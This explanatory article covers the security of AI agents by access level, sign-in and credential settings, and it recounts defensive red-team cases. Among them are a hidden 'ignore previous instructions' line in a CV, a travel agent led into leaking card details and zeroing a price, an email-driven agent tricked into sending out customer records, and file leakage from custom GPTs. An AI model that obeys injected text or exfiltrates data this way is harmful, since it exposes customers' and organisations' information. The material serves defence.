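# Internet-facing and organisation-only AI agents, and the risk of combining web access with sensitive knowledge

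## What does it mean for an AI agent to be internet-facing or organisation-only?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps and calls tools to carry out a task. Organisations use agents to answer customers' questions, look up staff policies or search through contracts, and connect them to files and databases so that the answers draw on real records. Every agent has an access level, the setting that determines who may use it. An internet-facing agent accepts messages from people outside the organisation, sometimes without a sign-in, while an organisation-only agent (called "open-to-organization" in some products) accepts them only from signed-in members. The access level matters for security because an agent that can read sensitive information can also repeat it. It does not fully determine the risk, because an organisation-only agent may still have web access, which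 is the ability to fetch information from the open internet or send information to it.

### The parts of an agent

In its guide to attacks on machine-learning systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an agent as a loop. Software sends a prompt to a model, processes the output, calls a function if the output names one, and places the result in the next prompt. If an employee asks an agent how much parental leave she has left, the model may first request a search of the staff handbook. The software runs the search and adds the relevant passage to the prompt. The model may then request a query to the leave database. It writes its answer only once a single prompt contains her question, the handbook passage and her leave record.

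The handbook is part of the agent's knowledge, which is the files, links and data sources it can consult when it answers. *Key Terms*, a glossary from the security software company Tenable, includes web pages and other external material in knowledge, along with internal documents, databases and "sensitive files". A published price list and a folder of medical certificates are both knowledge, so someone has to check the contents to learn how sensitive they are.

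The handbook search and the database query are tools, which are functions an agent can call. Some tools only read data, while others act, for example by sending an email or changing a record. Tenable's *Policies* treats these as separate risks: a tool that can read company data exposes it to anyone who uses the agent, while a tool that can modify data lets the agent change records or trigger actions. The claim about reading is too broad, because some agents look up only what the person asking has permission to see, while others use their creator's login for every user.

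### Where the labels appear

Security teams usually meet these terms in an agent inventory, a list of an organisation's AI agents. Tenable's *Agents* describes an inventory with a row for each agent and columns for its name, latest update, knowledge, tools, owner, the AI application it belongs to, and its access level. Tenable gives Web Search and Retrieval as examples of tools, and "internet-facing" and "open-to-organization" as examples of access levels. A row might list a folder of supplier agreements as the agent's knowledge, Web Search as its tool, a member of the legal department as its owner, and "open-to-organization" as its access level. Tenable's glossary has no entry for either access level. An agent may also be open only to its creator or to a few named colleagues.

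Other companies' inventories record much the same facts. Microsoft's table of agents has columns for who can use each agent, its data sources, its tools and its owners. Another column lists the agent's endpoints (the network addresses where it runs), with a flag for external connectivity. Microsoft says security staff can query this table to assess an agent's authentication, access control, tools and knowledge sources.

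BeyondTrust's *Agent inventory*, from another security vendor, includes other agents in its list of who can access an agent. If a public agent can call an organisation-only agent, a stranger may be able to reach the organisation-only agent through the public one. These sources are all vendors' manuals, so although they are good evidence of what an administrator sees on the screen, they provide no evidence of how often a dangerous configuration occurs.

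### Two meanings of "open to the web"

Tenable's glossary describes an agent that contains sensitive information and is "open to the web" as an example of a security problem. The phrase can mean that anyone on the web may send the agent a message, or that the agent itself may search the web, open pages or contact outside servers. The access level determines only who can send the agent a message, while its web access determines what it can fetch or contact.

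Isolating an agent restricts who can use it, but the instructions for doing so do not clearly separate the two meanings. Tenable's *Agent Details* says that an isolated agent can communicate only with its creator and the users with whom it is shared, and concludes that the agent "cannot connect through the internet". This could mean only that outsiders can no longer reach the agent, or it could mean that web search stops working as well. An administrator who assumes that isolation switches off web search could therefore be wrong.

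In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, administrators control who can use an agent separately from whether it can reach the web. With one control, they decide whether creators may publish agents that anyone with the link can use without signing in. A second covers public websites as a source of knowledge, and a third covers HTTP requests, which programs use to fetch and send material on the web. An administrator can therefore require every user to sign in while still allowing HTTP requests, or allow anonymous chat and block the requests.

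Some agents search the web for signed-in users. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio product terms update for Bing query data*, a notice to customers about a change in early 2026, covers the queries sent to the Bing search engine when signed-in people use Copilot Studio. Microsoft promises in the notice to keep this data confidential and not to use it for advertising or AI training. A query to a search company under such terms is a more limited channel than a request to any address on the internet, but text leaves the agent in both cases.

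### Prompt injection and exfiltration

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the agent. A visitor to a shop's chat page might tell the agent to disregard its rules and print the customer records in its context. NIST notes that even without such a trick, a user can sometimes extract database rows or the text of a PDF by asking for them, although the application's designer meant the model only to summarise them.

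In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker who never talks to the agent places instructions in content that the agent will later read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model may follow the hidden line.

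OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term "prompt injection" only for cases in which a third party, rather than the user or the AI, misleads the model. NIST's definition also includes direct injection, such as a stranger typing a trick into a public chat window. Both kinds matter here because the access level affects them differently. Direct injection requires permission to use the agent, so an organisation-only setting blocks attackers who have no account. Indirect injection only requires putting text where the agent will find it, which anyone who can publish a web page can do if the agent reads the web.

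OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the persuasion and pretence that fraudsters use on people. The text of an attack therefore doesn't have to look like a computer command.

The attacks discussed here usually aim at exfiltration. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, quotes NIST's definition of the term as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". An agent may exfiltrate information using only steps that the organisation permits, such as reading a file and using a tool, but send it to the wrong recipient. NIST gives the example of an attacker who prompts a model in an email program to forward certain messages to the attacker's inbox. In another of its examples, injected text makes a model request a web address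 that the attacker controls, with the user's data inside the request. A program has to send out a page's address to fetch the page, and the address can contain other text, so an agent that can open any page can also send information out.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Databases have a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, someone types code in SQL, the language of database queries, into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the user's text as an instruction. David C argues that language models allow no equivalent. A database engine processes instructions and data differently, but a model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the text so far, in the same way whether that text is the developer's rules, the user's question or a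 paragraph from a stranger's web page.

Developers do try to mark the difference by labelling each passage as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and by training models to use tool output as information without obeying it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer a passage's source more from how it sounds than from its label, so they can give outside text a user's authority if it reads like a user's request. David C describes such measures as overlays, which impose a distinction that the technology itself lacks and can make an attack harder without ruling it out.

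Researchers can measure how well a model keeps instructions and data apart by inserting an unrelated instruction into each in turn and comparing the outputs. For instance, the task might be to summarise an article, and the insertion might be a question about the capital of France. A model scores well if it answers the question when the question is in the instructions but not when it is in the article. *ASIDE* (2025), a paper on building this separation into the model's architecture, uses 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs for the test. A high score means that the model usually keeps instructions and data apart on those examples, whereas a parameterised query does so for every input, including one that an attacker has carefully prepared.

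Both hostile and harmless text can mislead an agent. According to *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), real failures often come from harmless material that looks like an instruction, such as a to-do note, a formatting hint or a trace left by another system. An agent that finds "send the final version to all suppliers" in an old meeting note might mistake it for a request.

People on different sides of the industry agree that prompt injection has no cure yet. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as writing that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", which carries some weight because OpenAI sells agents. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software-security organisation OWASP, called it an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI. These statements do not prove that a solution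 is impossible, and David C writes only that there is "a good chance" of never having one as complete as the remedy for SQL injection.

He recommends that organisations deciding today think of the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged component that someone without those privileges can manipulate into acting for them. In the worst case, the attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. NIST likewise advises designers to assume that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it. On that assumption, an agent's danger depends on what data it can access and where its output can go.

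### Four example agents

The four invented agents below differ in exactly these respects. None of them can send email.

| Agent | Users | Web access | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAQ bot | Anyone | None | Published web pages |
| Customer agent | Anyone | None | Customer database |
| HR agent | Signed-in staff | None | Personnel records |
| Research agent | Signed-in staff | Searches the web and opens pages | Confidential contracts |

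The routes out of each agent are as follows:

- The FAQ bot's replies go to anyone, but the pages behind them are already public.
- The customer agent's replies go to anyone and can contain customers' records.
- The HR agent's replies go only to staff, so it has no direct route to outsiders, although one employee might obtain another's records.
- The research agent's replies also go only to staff, but its web requests go to outside servers and can contain text from the contracts.

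An inventory's access column would list the FAQ bot and the customer agent as internet-facing, and the HR agent and the research agent as organisation-only. Sorting the agents by that column alone would wrongly put the research agent among the safe ones and the FAQ bot among the dangerous ones, even though the FAQ bot could leak almost nothing beyond its own instructions.

The HR agent is the hardest to judge from the table. If it also reads job applications, a hidden line in a CV could distort its assessment of a candidate, even though the candidate cannot use the agent. Leaking personnel records to that candidate would also require a way to send data out. The chat window might provide one. NIST notes that attackers may exploit the display of images in a model's reply, because loading an image from an outside server sends that server a request that can contain data. An email tool would provide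 another, and adding one would not change the agent's "open-to-organization" entry in the access column.

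## Who sets an agent's access level, and whose permissions does the agent use?

The person who builds an agent, whom vendors call its maker, usually chooses its access level within limits that administrators set. This level determines who can use the agent. The maker separately chooses which login the agent uses to open files and query databases, and that login determines what the agent can fetch for its users. An organisation-only agent that uses one employee's login can therefore give other employees records that only that employee has permission to open.

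### Sign-in and sharing in Copilot Studio

In Copilot Studio, the maker chooses how users sign in. That choice determines whether the maker can restrict the agent to particular people, because the product must identify a user before it can check them against a list of permitted users. The table below follows Microsoft's current documentation and refers to Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's accounts.

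| Sign-in option | Who can chat | Can the maker choose particular users? |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | Anyone who has the link or finds the agent | No |
| Authenticate with Microsoft | People who sign in through Entra ID | Yes |
| Authenticate manually, with Entra ID | People who sign in, if the maker requires it | Yes, if the maker requires sign-in |
| Authenticate manually, with another provider | Anyone who signs in through that provider, if the maker requires it | No |

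An agent can require a sign-in without being organisation-only. Microsoft gives Google and Facebook as examples of other sign-in providers, and members of the public can open accounts with both. Unless the organisation adds its own restriction, signing in through such a provider may identify people from outside the organisation but still let them use the agent.

With manual sign-in, the maker can also turn off a setting called "Require users to sign in". The agent then chats with anyone until it reaches a topic (a prepared part of the conversation) that needs a login. Changes to these settings take effect only when the maker publishes the agent again, so a mistake remains in the running agent until the maker publishes the correction.

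If the sign-in option allows it, the maker can share the agent with individuals, a security group or everyone in the organisation, according to Microsoft's *Share agents with other users*.

Administrators can overrule the maker with a data policy, which is a set of rules about what makers may do. The policy can remove the "No authentication" option from a single environment (a separate area for building and running agents) or from the whole organisation. Microsoft is also previewing a control over which sign-in types makers may choose. Its "No authentication" setting allows any type, including anonymous chat, while "Allow all supported authentication methods" blocks anonymous chat despite its name. Of the two stricter settings, one allows only Entra ID accounts and the other allows only the automatic Microsoft sign-in.

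The new control also affects agents that people already use. If an administrator forbids a published agent's sign-in type, the agent stops answering until someone corrects its settings. Administrators can also cap the number of people a maker shares an agent with, but Microsoft enforces this cap when someone tries to share, so a new cap probably doesn't remove existing users' access.

Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the agent-security company Zenity, calls data policies a governance tool rather than a security mechanism, and says they are very easy to bypass. He wrote this in Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for 15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024), the notes to a conference talk. Zenity sells its own protection for Copilot Studio, and Microsoft has changed the policies since then. His remark is a good reason to test a policy before relying on it, but it is not evidence that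 the current version fails.

### From public by default to Microsoft sign-in

Many early Copilot Studio agents were public because their makers had not changed the default settings. In Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024), Bargury describes how a maker could also build their identity into an agent. A stranger could then use the agent over the internet without logging in, and the agent would act with the maker's identity. Bargury found tens of thousands of open agents by searching the web. He told Dark Reading that Microsoft had since fixed the problems and given administrators more control.

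Microsoft announced the safer default, under which all bots "now start requiring authenticated access", in its archived release plan *Configure enterprise-level security for Copilot Studio*. Makers could still change the setting. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found Microsoft sign-in already selected when he tested the product for *Protect Your Copilots*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. But he knew of a case where that option produced an error, and the maker chose "No authentication" to make the agent work. A data policy could have blocked that choice, but these policies were off by default at the time.

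Microsoft (2025) later announced that administrators no longer had to run a script to opt in to data policy enforcement. It also previewed a way to require Entra ID sign-in for every conversation with an agent. A maker who selects "No authentication" now sees a warning while building the agent and another when publishing it.

The new default may not apply to older agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, classic chatbots, an earlier type of agent, do not require a sign-in by default. In a February 2026 post about common mistakes, Microsoft lists authentication "left in its default state" as one reason agents end up public, although the same post states that authentication is on by default. Classic chatbots would explain the discrepancy, but Microsoft does not give that explanation. An administrator therefore has to check the setting of each existing agent.

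### Audiences in ChatGPT workspaces

A ChatGPT workspace is the part of ChatGPT that an organisation manages, with its own members and administrators. Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files, offer the widest choice of audience. According to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, a maker may be able to share one with:

- people or groups whom the maker invites
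- anyone in the workspace who has the link
- everyone in the workspace
- anyone at all who has the link
- the public, through the GPT Store.

OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* explains that administrators can restrict makers to the invite-only or workspace levels. OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs, including public ones. Members of the Enterprise workspaces affected so far have been unable to create new custom GPTs since 26 October 2026. OpenAI has scheduled the standard retirement for 11 December, with extensions into February 2027 for some workspaces.

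OpenAI is moving makers to plugins, which combine instructions, reference files and connections to other services. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* states that new workspace plugins start private. If administrators allow it, the maker can then share a plugin with invited people, with workspace members who have the link, or through the workspace's directory. Publishing a plugin in that directory does not make it public.

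Workspace agents are a separate product for repeated tasks, such as following up on meetings or sorting purchase requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists three general access settings: private, available to anyone in the organisation with the link, and listed in the organisation's directory. The maker can also invite named colleagues or groups. None of these settings gives the general public access. At launch, the feature was off by default for Enterprise workspaces. Administrators who enable it can decide separately who may use, build and publish agents.

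Removing a person's access to a workspace agent can take more than one step. Anyone who joins a group gains access to the agents shared with it, but a person may also have an individual invitation, which remains valid after the group's access is removed. Anyone with permission to chat with an agent can also view its instructions and tools, so a maker who writes a client's name or a password in the instructions discloses it to every user.

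A maker can also connect a workspace agent to a channel in Slack, a workplace messaging service, where people can ask it questions. OpenAI advises makers who have connected their personal accounts to use a trusted channel containing only company employees. If the channel includes a contractor or a client, that person might be able to question the agent even if its ChatGPT setting limits access to members of the organisation.

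Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office software, has its own agent builder, which is more open by default and lets every user share agents with the whole organisation. Administrators can restrict this right to particular people or groups. Unless they do, each maker decides how widely to share an agent.

### Whose login the agent uses

Suppose a personnel manager builds the HR agent described earlier and connects it to the personnel database. If the agent uses each person's login, an employee who asks about salaries sees only the records she could have opened herself. If it uses the manager's login, the same question can return everyone's salary, even though the access level is "organisation-only" in both cases.

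The manager's login in this example serves as maker credentials, the creator's own login that some agents use on behalf of every user. Microsoft warns that maker credentials can lead to oversharing of data and capabilities. If the manager is allowed to change records, an employee might also be able to change them through the agent.

Microsoft's February 2026 post is inconsistent about whose credentials tools use by default, so it is unclear how often makers deliberately choose to have an agent use their own. It says that tools in Copilot Studio use the end user's credentials by default and that a maker who changes this sees a warning, but elsewhere it says that maker credentials are the default for "certain tools". Bargury's 2024 notes add that agents used maker credentials by default for many months, and that the option remained popular afterwards. Someone reviewing an agent therefore needs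 to check whose credentials each tool uses.

Administrators can now forbid maker credentials altogether. In a notice reposted by the company itelio, Microsoft scheduled the general release of this control for 25 August 2026. The control applies to all of an agent's tools, and administrators can enable it for particular environments. It is off by default, so organisations that have taken no action still depend on their makers' choices.

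Makers have a practical reason to prefer a shared login. Microsoft's sharing guide notes that an agent may work for its maker but fail for colleagues, because each user has their own connection to an outside service. One of Microsoft's remedies is a service principal, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. This avoids exposing everything the maker can open. But every user still gets whatever the service principal can open, so the organisation has to give it as little access as possible.

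OpenAI offers a similar choice for workspace agents. Each person can connect their own account (an "end-user account"), or everyone who runs the agent can use one shared connection (an "agent-owned account"). OpenAI recommends a service account for the shared connection, and warns that using the maker's personal account can let other people read the maker's data or act as the maker. Administrators can withhold permission to publish agents with shared connections.

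In Slack, makers generally have to use a shared connection because Slack cannot pause a task while each person logs in, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). Moving an agent from ChatGPT to Slack can therefore change both who may use the agent and whose permissions it uses. A team might build and test an agent with individual logins, find it safe, and then remove that protection to use it in a Slack channel.

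Makers can narrow a shared connection, for instance by limiting an agent to a single Google document. These limits apply to the agent's requests, and OpenAI cautions that they do not filter the results. If a maker forbids searching a mailbox for the word "confidential", a permitted search for a customer's name could still return a message containing that word.

Plugins generally use each person's own permissions. Sharing a plugin does not change what a connected account can open, and each recipient must complete any login an app requires. However, some apps use a connection that an administrator set up for the workspace, so it is worth checking which connection each app uses.

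### Microsoft's help desk agent

Microsoft's February 2026 post gives an invented example in which both settings are wrong. A member of a support team builds a help desk agent and connects it to an internal database so that it can look up customer information. The connection uses a Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool; MCP is a standard way of linking models to other software. The maker then turns authentication off, reasoning that the agent is "only" shared internally.

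Anyone with the link can now ask the agent about a customer. Whether the agent can answer depends on which login the database tool uses. If the tool required each user's own login, a stranger's request would fail, since Microsoft's documentation warns that such tools stop working when authentication is turned off. To work as the maker intended, the tool must use a stored login, probably the maker's own. Either of two changes would help: requiring sign-in would limit the agent to staff, and requiring individual logins would stop strangers from getting records.

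The example also contradicts Microsoft's general documentation, which says that an agent without authentication "can only access public information and resources". This is reasonably accurate for an agent whose tools all depend on the user's login, but a maker who read it as a guarantee could easily build an agent like the help desk one by mistake.

Microsoft uses the example to introduce ten misconfigurations it has seen in real organisations. The table below compares them with the example. "Implied" means the agent would probably not work as described without the misconfiguration.

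| Misconfiguration | What can go wrong | In the help desk agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing with the whole organisation or broad groups | People with unrelated jobs can use the agent | Yes |
| No authentication | Anyone with the link can use it | Yes |
| Risky HTTP requests | The agent bypasses the checks built into Microsoft's ready-made connections | Not mentioned |
| Email to outside addresses or to recipients chosen by the model | Internal data can leave by email | Not mentioned |
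| Dormant agents, connections or actions | Forgotten routes to data keep working | Not mentioned |
| Maker credentials | Every user has the maker's reach | Implied |
| Passwords or keys written into the agent | People who can view its design can copy them | Not mentioned |
| MCP tools that nobody reviews | The agent can reach more than its task requires | Possibly |
| Missing or incomplete instructions | Users can more easily divert the agent from its purpose | Possibly |
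| No active owner | Nobody maintains the agent or answers for it | Not mentioned |

Microsoft says that the agent has more than half of the ten problems, or at least six, but it does not list them, and the story accounts for five at most. The post is useful as a list of things to check, but it gives no figures for how often Microsoft sees each problem, and it promotes Microsoft's own security product, Defender, as a way to find them.

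### What broad sharing exposes inside an organisation

Requiring a sign-in would keep strangers away from the help desk agent, but every employee could still use it. Microsoft warns that when an agent is shared this widely, staff who don't understand its purpose may trigger a sensitive action by accident, and an attacker who controls an account with few permissions can use the agent to get access that the account doesn't have.

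Someone who steals a canteen worker's password may be able to see more than the menus and staff rotas that the worker's account opens. If the HR agent is open to everyone and uses the personnel manager's login, the thief can ask it for salaries and sickness records. The limits on the canteen worker's account don't prevent this, because the agent never uses that account to query the database. If the agent used each person's own login, the thief could see only what the canteen worker can see.

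Organisations often give guest accounts to contractors and business partners, and Bargury's notes warn that sharing with "everyone in the organisation" can include these guests. At a 2023 conference, he showed that guests could use credentials shared in this way to copy entire company databases. That demonstration predates Copilot Studio and involved Microsoft's tools for building apps with little code, so it doesn't establish what a guest can do with a current agent. Still, it gives administrators a reason to check whether an "open-to-organization" agent admits guests.

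These permissions can last longer than anyone intended. A published agent remains available after people stop using it, and an action that uses its maker's login may still work. When a maker leaves, a Copilot Studio agent can remain in service with no active owner. In managed workspaces, OpenAI instead transfers a departing maker's custom GPTs to a workspace owner and marks them as unassigned. The workspace owner is then formally responsible for the GPTs, but still has to review their users and connections.

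### How an inventory reads and changes the access level

Many security teams use an inventory to find such agents rather than searching one platform at a time. Tenable (2026) explains in its user guide that its product imports information from ChatGPT Enterprise or Microsoft Copilot once an administrator has connected them. The value in the access column is therefore copied from a setting in another product. Security staff can filter the list by access level and open an agent's details to see its instructions, tools and sharing status.

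They can also change the setting from the inventory. If they press "Isolate Agent", Tenable changes the agent in ChatGPT itself so that only its creator and the people it is shared with can access it. It is unclear whether the guide's phrase "cannot connect through the internet" also covers the agent's own web access.

The evidence suggests that an agent's access level does not determine whether it can search the web. Tenable presents isolation as the way to change an agent's access level, but it lists Web Search in a separate column, under tools, and its steps for isolating an agent do not mention removing any tool. The guide also says that the organisation "no longer has access to the agent", which again concerns who can reach the agent. Makers of OpenAI's workspace agents likewise choose the audience in one place and add web search in another.

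Web search therefore probably still works after isolation. An administrator could check this by isolating a harmless test agent that has web search and asking it to look up something published that day. Until someone runs that test, it would be unsafe to rely on isolation to secure the research agent, which would have fewer users but might keep its web access.

If isolation preserves direct shares, as Tenable's wording implies, an "isolated" GPT could still be available to thousands of people. OpenAI lets a maker share a custom GPT directly with up to 100 recipients, and counts a group as one recipient regardless of its size. Whoever isolates an agent should therefore check afterwards which people and groups still have access.

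Tenable last revised the guide in January 2026, three months before the date on OpenAI's security overview for workspace agents. Its instructions refer to OpenAI agents without distinguishing custom GPTs from workspace agents. Custom GPTs will soon disappear from many workspaces, so customers need to know whether the button works the same way for workspace agents.

### When a change leaves no trace

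An inventory provides the current setting, while an audit log is supposed to show who changed it and when. In Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), the monitoring company reports that some changes to Copilot Studio agents never reached Microsoft's audit log. Its researchers created an agent in August 2025, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and searched the log. Four types of event that Microsoft had promised to record were missing:

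- changing the agent's authentication
- changing the settings of App Insights, a service that can record its conversations
- sharing the agent
- publishing it.

The gaps would have helped an attacker who already had permission to edit an agent. The attacker could remove the sign-in requirement, turn off conversation recording and publish the new version. They could then question the agent anonymously from outside the organisation. Microsoft's separate record of Copilot conversations would not help investigators, because it covers only signed-in users. Datadog describes this sequence as a possibility and does not report that anyone used it.

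Microsoft reproduced the problem, rated it "Important" and changed the logging. Datadog confirmed in October 2025 that all four types of event were reaching the log. In November, its researchers found that the log was again missing changes to authentication and to conversation recording. Microsoft said in December that it was developing another fix. In further tests Datadog saw the events only occasionally or not at all, and on 2 March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the fault.

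Microsoft confirmed the original gap. The later fault is in dispute, as it was when Datadog published its findings on 10 March 2026. Datadog has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells software that searches these logs for suspicious changes, but it published enough detail for customers to repeat the test. An administrator can change the authentication of a harmless agent, publish it, and look for the event in the log a day later.

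If the event is missing, regular checks of each agent's current setting can give some protection. Microsoft's hunting queries can find agents that require no authentication, and one of these queries detected the help desk agent. But a daily check would miss an agent that someone made public at 10 a.m. and changed back at noon.

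## What can strangers get from an agent that is open to the internet?

A stranger who can chat with an internet-facing agent can often obtain anything the agent can look up, including material its maker never meant to publish. Usually, the stranger finds the agent, asks what information it has and what it can do, and then asks for that information. For example, a stranger might ask the customer agent described earlier which records it can search, learn that it looks up orders by number, and request someone else's order. Unless the agent's tools check who is asking, the maker's written instructions to the model are the only obstacle, and the stranger can keep rephrasing the request.

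### How strangers find agents

Outsiders can find an agent even when its maker assumes it is private because only a few colleagues have the link. Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon* explains that Copilot Studio builds each agent's web address from a few parts. Outsiders can look up some of these parts and guess the others, because many makers keep the default values and give their agents obvious names. Zenity automated the guessing and discovered tens of thousands of Copilot Studio agents.

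Microsoft's servers also responded differently depending on whether an agent did not exist, required a sign-in or was open to anyone. An outsider could therefore learn that an organisation had an agent for, say, payroll questions, even if only staff could use it.

Zenity's 2026 survey also covered agents made with OpenAI's Agent Builder, custom GPTs, and open-source middleware, the software that connects agents to other systems. According to a published summary of their conference talk, Efrat and Ben Chaim (2026), in *Total Recon*, reported tens of thousands of publicly accessible agents, of which thousands required no authentication. Zenity's own post uses "tens of thousands" for Copilot Studio agents that exist, whether or not they answer outsiders. Its findings are easier to interpret when separated as follows:

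| Agents | What Zenity reported |
|---|---|
| Exist at an address that outsiders can find | Tens of thousands |
| Answer people who have not signed in | Thousands |
| Hold something sensitive | Examples, but no total |

Custom GPTs only partly fit the second row. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* states that users must sign in before chatting with any GPT, including a public one. But anyone can open a free ChatGPT account, so strangers can still use a public GPT, and a count of agents that need no sign-in would leave it out.

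One sensitive agent, built in Copilot Studio, contained a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company. Zenity explains that makers sometimes attach documents directly to an agent, which can then return the contents without a further login. This single case does not show how many other companies were exposed in the same way.

Zenity cautions that finding a public agent is "not necessarily, by itself, evidence of a vulnerability". Many organisations want the public to use their agents. When Zenity's researchers found clear exposure of sensitive data, they tried to warn the owner, but sometimes struggled to work out whom to contact. Zenity has also released an open-source tool to help organisations look for their own exposed agents.

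### Tenable's travel-booking agent

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test of how easily an agent can be persuaded to disclose customers' data. The company's researchers built a Copilot Studio agent that helped customers book trips. They stored invented names and card details in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing files and lists, and gave the agent tools to create, read and update reservations, along with restrictive instructions.

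When the researchers asked what tools the agent had, it would not list them. They then reworded the question to look like part of the agent's own instructions, and the agent described its actions in detail.

The researchers got the card details without any such trick. They had chosen a tool that fetched one reservation at a time, expecting it to limit each customer to a single booking. When they asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent ran the tool repeatedly and returned the card details for all three. They also told the agent to reduce the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did, because its permission to update a reservation included the price.

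Much of the fault lay in the design of the tools, which didn't check that a reservation belonged to the person asking for it. An ordinary website with the same gap could leak bookings to anyone who typed in a different reservation number. A more cautious model might have refused some of the requests, but a tool that could open only the signed-in customer's booking would have protected other customers' bookings whatever the model did. Tenable recommends separating sensitive data from the rest and limiting updates to particular fields.

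Tenable does not report any fix by Microsoft, which cannot know which customers should see which bookings. Tenable built the agent itself and sells software for finding such problems, so the test is evidence that this design can fail, but it doesn't show how many travel companies use it.

### Zenity's customer-service agent

An agent can be open to strangers without a public chat window. In October 2024, Microsoft published a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The agent read messages sent to a customer-service inbox, looked up each customer's previous dealings with the firm, and emailed the request to a suitable consultant.

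*A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how Zenity built a simplified copy of this agent and attacked it. The copy had a file listing the employee responsible for each account, a tool for reading customer records in Salesforce (a widely used customer database), and a tool for sending email. Zenity's tester sent the inbox a message that claimed to correct the agent's instructions. The agent replied with the names of its knowledge sources, and it listed its tools in response to a similar message.

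In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the tester used this information to email the agent and ask by name for the file of account owners. The agent sent back the whole file, about ten rows. Another email told it to fetch customer records from Salesforce, and it returned dozens, as many as would fit in one message. No employee had to click on anything or approve the replies. Zenity exaggerates in calling this the exfiltration of the company's entire customer database, although an attacker could presumably have got more records by sending more emails.

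Requiring users to sign in to a chat page would not have prevented this, because the inbox accepted messages from anyone. Zenity recommends listing the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. That would suit an agent that serves a few known suppliers, but a company that wants enquiries from new customers cannot list their addresses in advance. Such a company would have to restrict what the agent can look up or whom it can email instead.

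Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March and issued a fix on 24 April, after which Zenity's emails no longer worked. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000. It did not explain the fix in detail, but Zenity's tests suggested that the fix was mainly a classifier, a filter that tries to recognise malicious text. Zenity warned that an attacker could find other wording to get past it.

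Claw Times reports that the security company Capsule found a similar flaw, which allowed attacks on Copilot Studio agents through SharePoint forms. According to the report, Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, but the patch did not fully prevent data from escaping.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls Zenity's account "sobering", but admits to an instinctive suspicion of security researchers because they often exaggerate. Microsoft's confirmation and payment are good evidence that the attack worked. However, Zenity attacked only its own copy, and its account does not show that anyone took data from McKinsey's agent.

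### Files uploaded to custom GPTs

The GPT Store, OpenAI's public catalogue of custom GPTs, allowed researchers to study leakage on a much larger scale. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analysed catalogue data on 651,022 GPTs from July 2024. Almost a quarter of these, 154,870, had knowledge files, averaging four each. The researchers also held short conversations with 1,466 GPTs, including many of the most popular and a random selection of others. They recorded the visible replies and the data that passed between the user's browser and OpenAI's servers.

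They found five routes by which information about the files could escape:

| Route | What an outsider could get | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue data | Number and types of files | Covered all 154,870 GPTs with files |
| Start of a conversation | File names, types and sizes | Sent before the GPT gave any answer |
| Retrieval, the search for relevant passages | Full text of some files | Affected 55.3% of files in the tested GPTs |
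| Code Interpreter, a tool that runs code | The original files | Worked on 95.95% of tested GPTs with the tool on, and none with it off |
| Asking the GPT | Names and contents, sometimes invented | Correct file names 84% of the time with Code Interpreter on, 65% with it off |

The first three routes did not require persuading the model. OpenAI's servers sent the information to the user's browser even though the ChatGPT page did not need to display it, so anyone who inspected the traffic could read it. During retrieval, the servers sent the text of a GPT's smallest files until the total reached about 100,000 tokens.

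The Code Interpreter flaw was more serious because it exposed whole files in their original form. OpenAI allowed only a GPT's maker to download its knowledge files, and other users got an error if they followed a download link. But the restriction did not apply to copies, which the GPT could make when a user asked. Shen and colleagues tested this on 450 randomly chosen GPTs with knowledge files. Code Interpreter was on in 296 of them, and 284 of those let the researchers download files. Assuming the same rate across the catalogue, they estimated that about 80,000 GPTs were at risk, which together held nearly 390,000 files.

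Two of the researchers examined 566 of the leaked PDFs. They judged that 163 infringed copyright and 365 were probably legitimate, and could not classify the other 38. The infringing files included commercial textbooks, training materials for certification exams and internal forms from a publicly listed company. The researchers sorted the files by copyright status rather than confidentiality, so their figures do not measure how many makers lost a secret, and the 95.95% figure counts a leaked lecture handout the same as a leaked contract.

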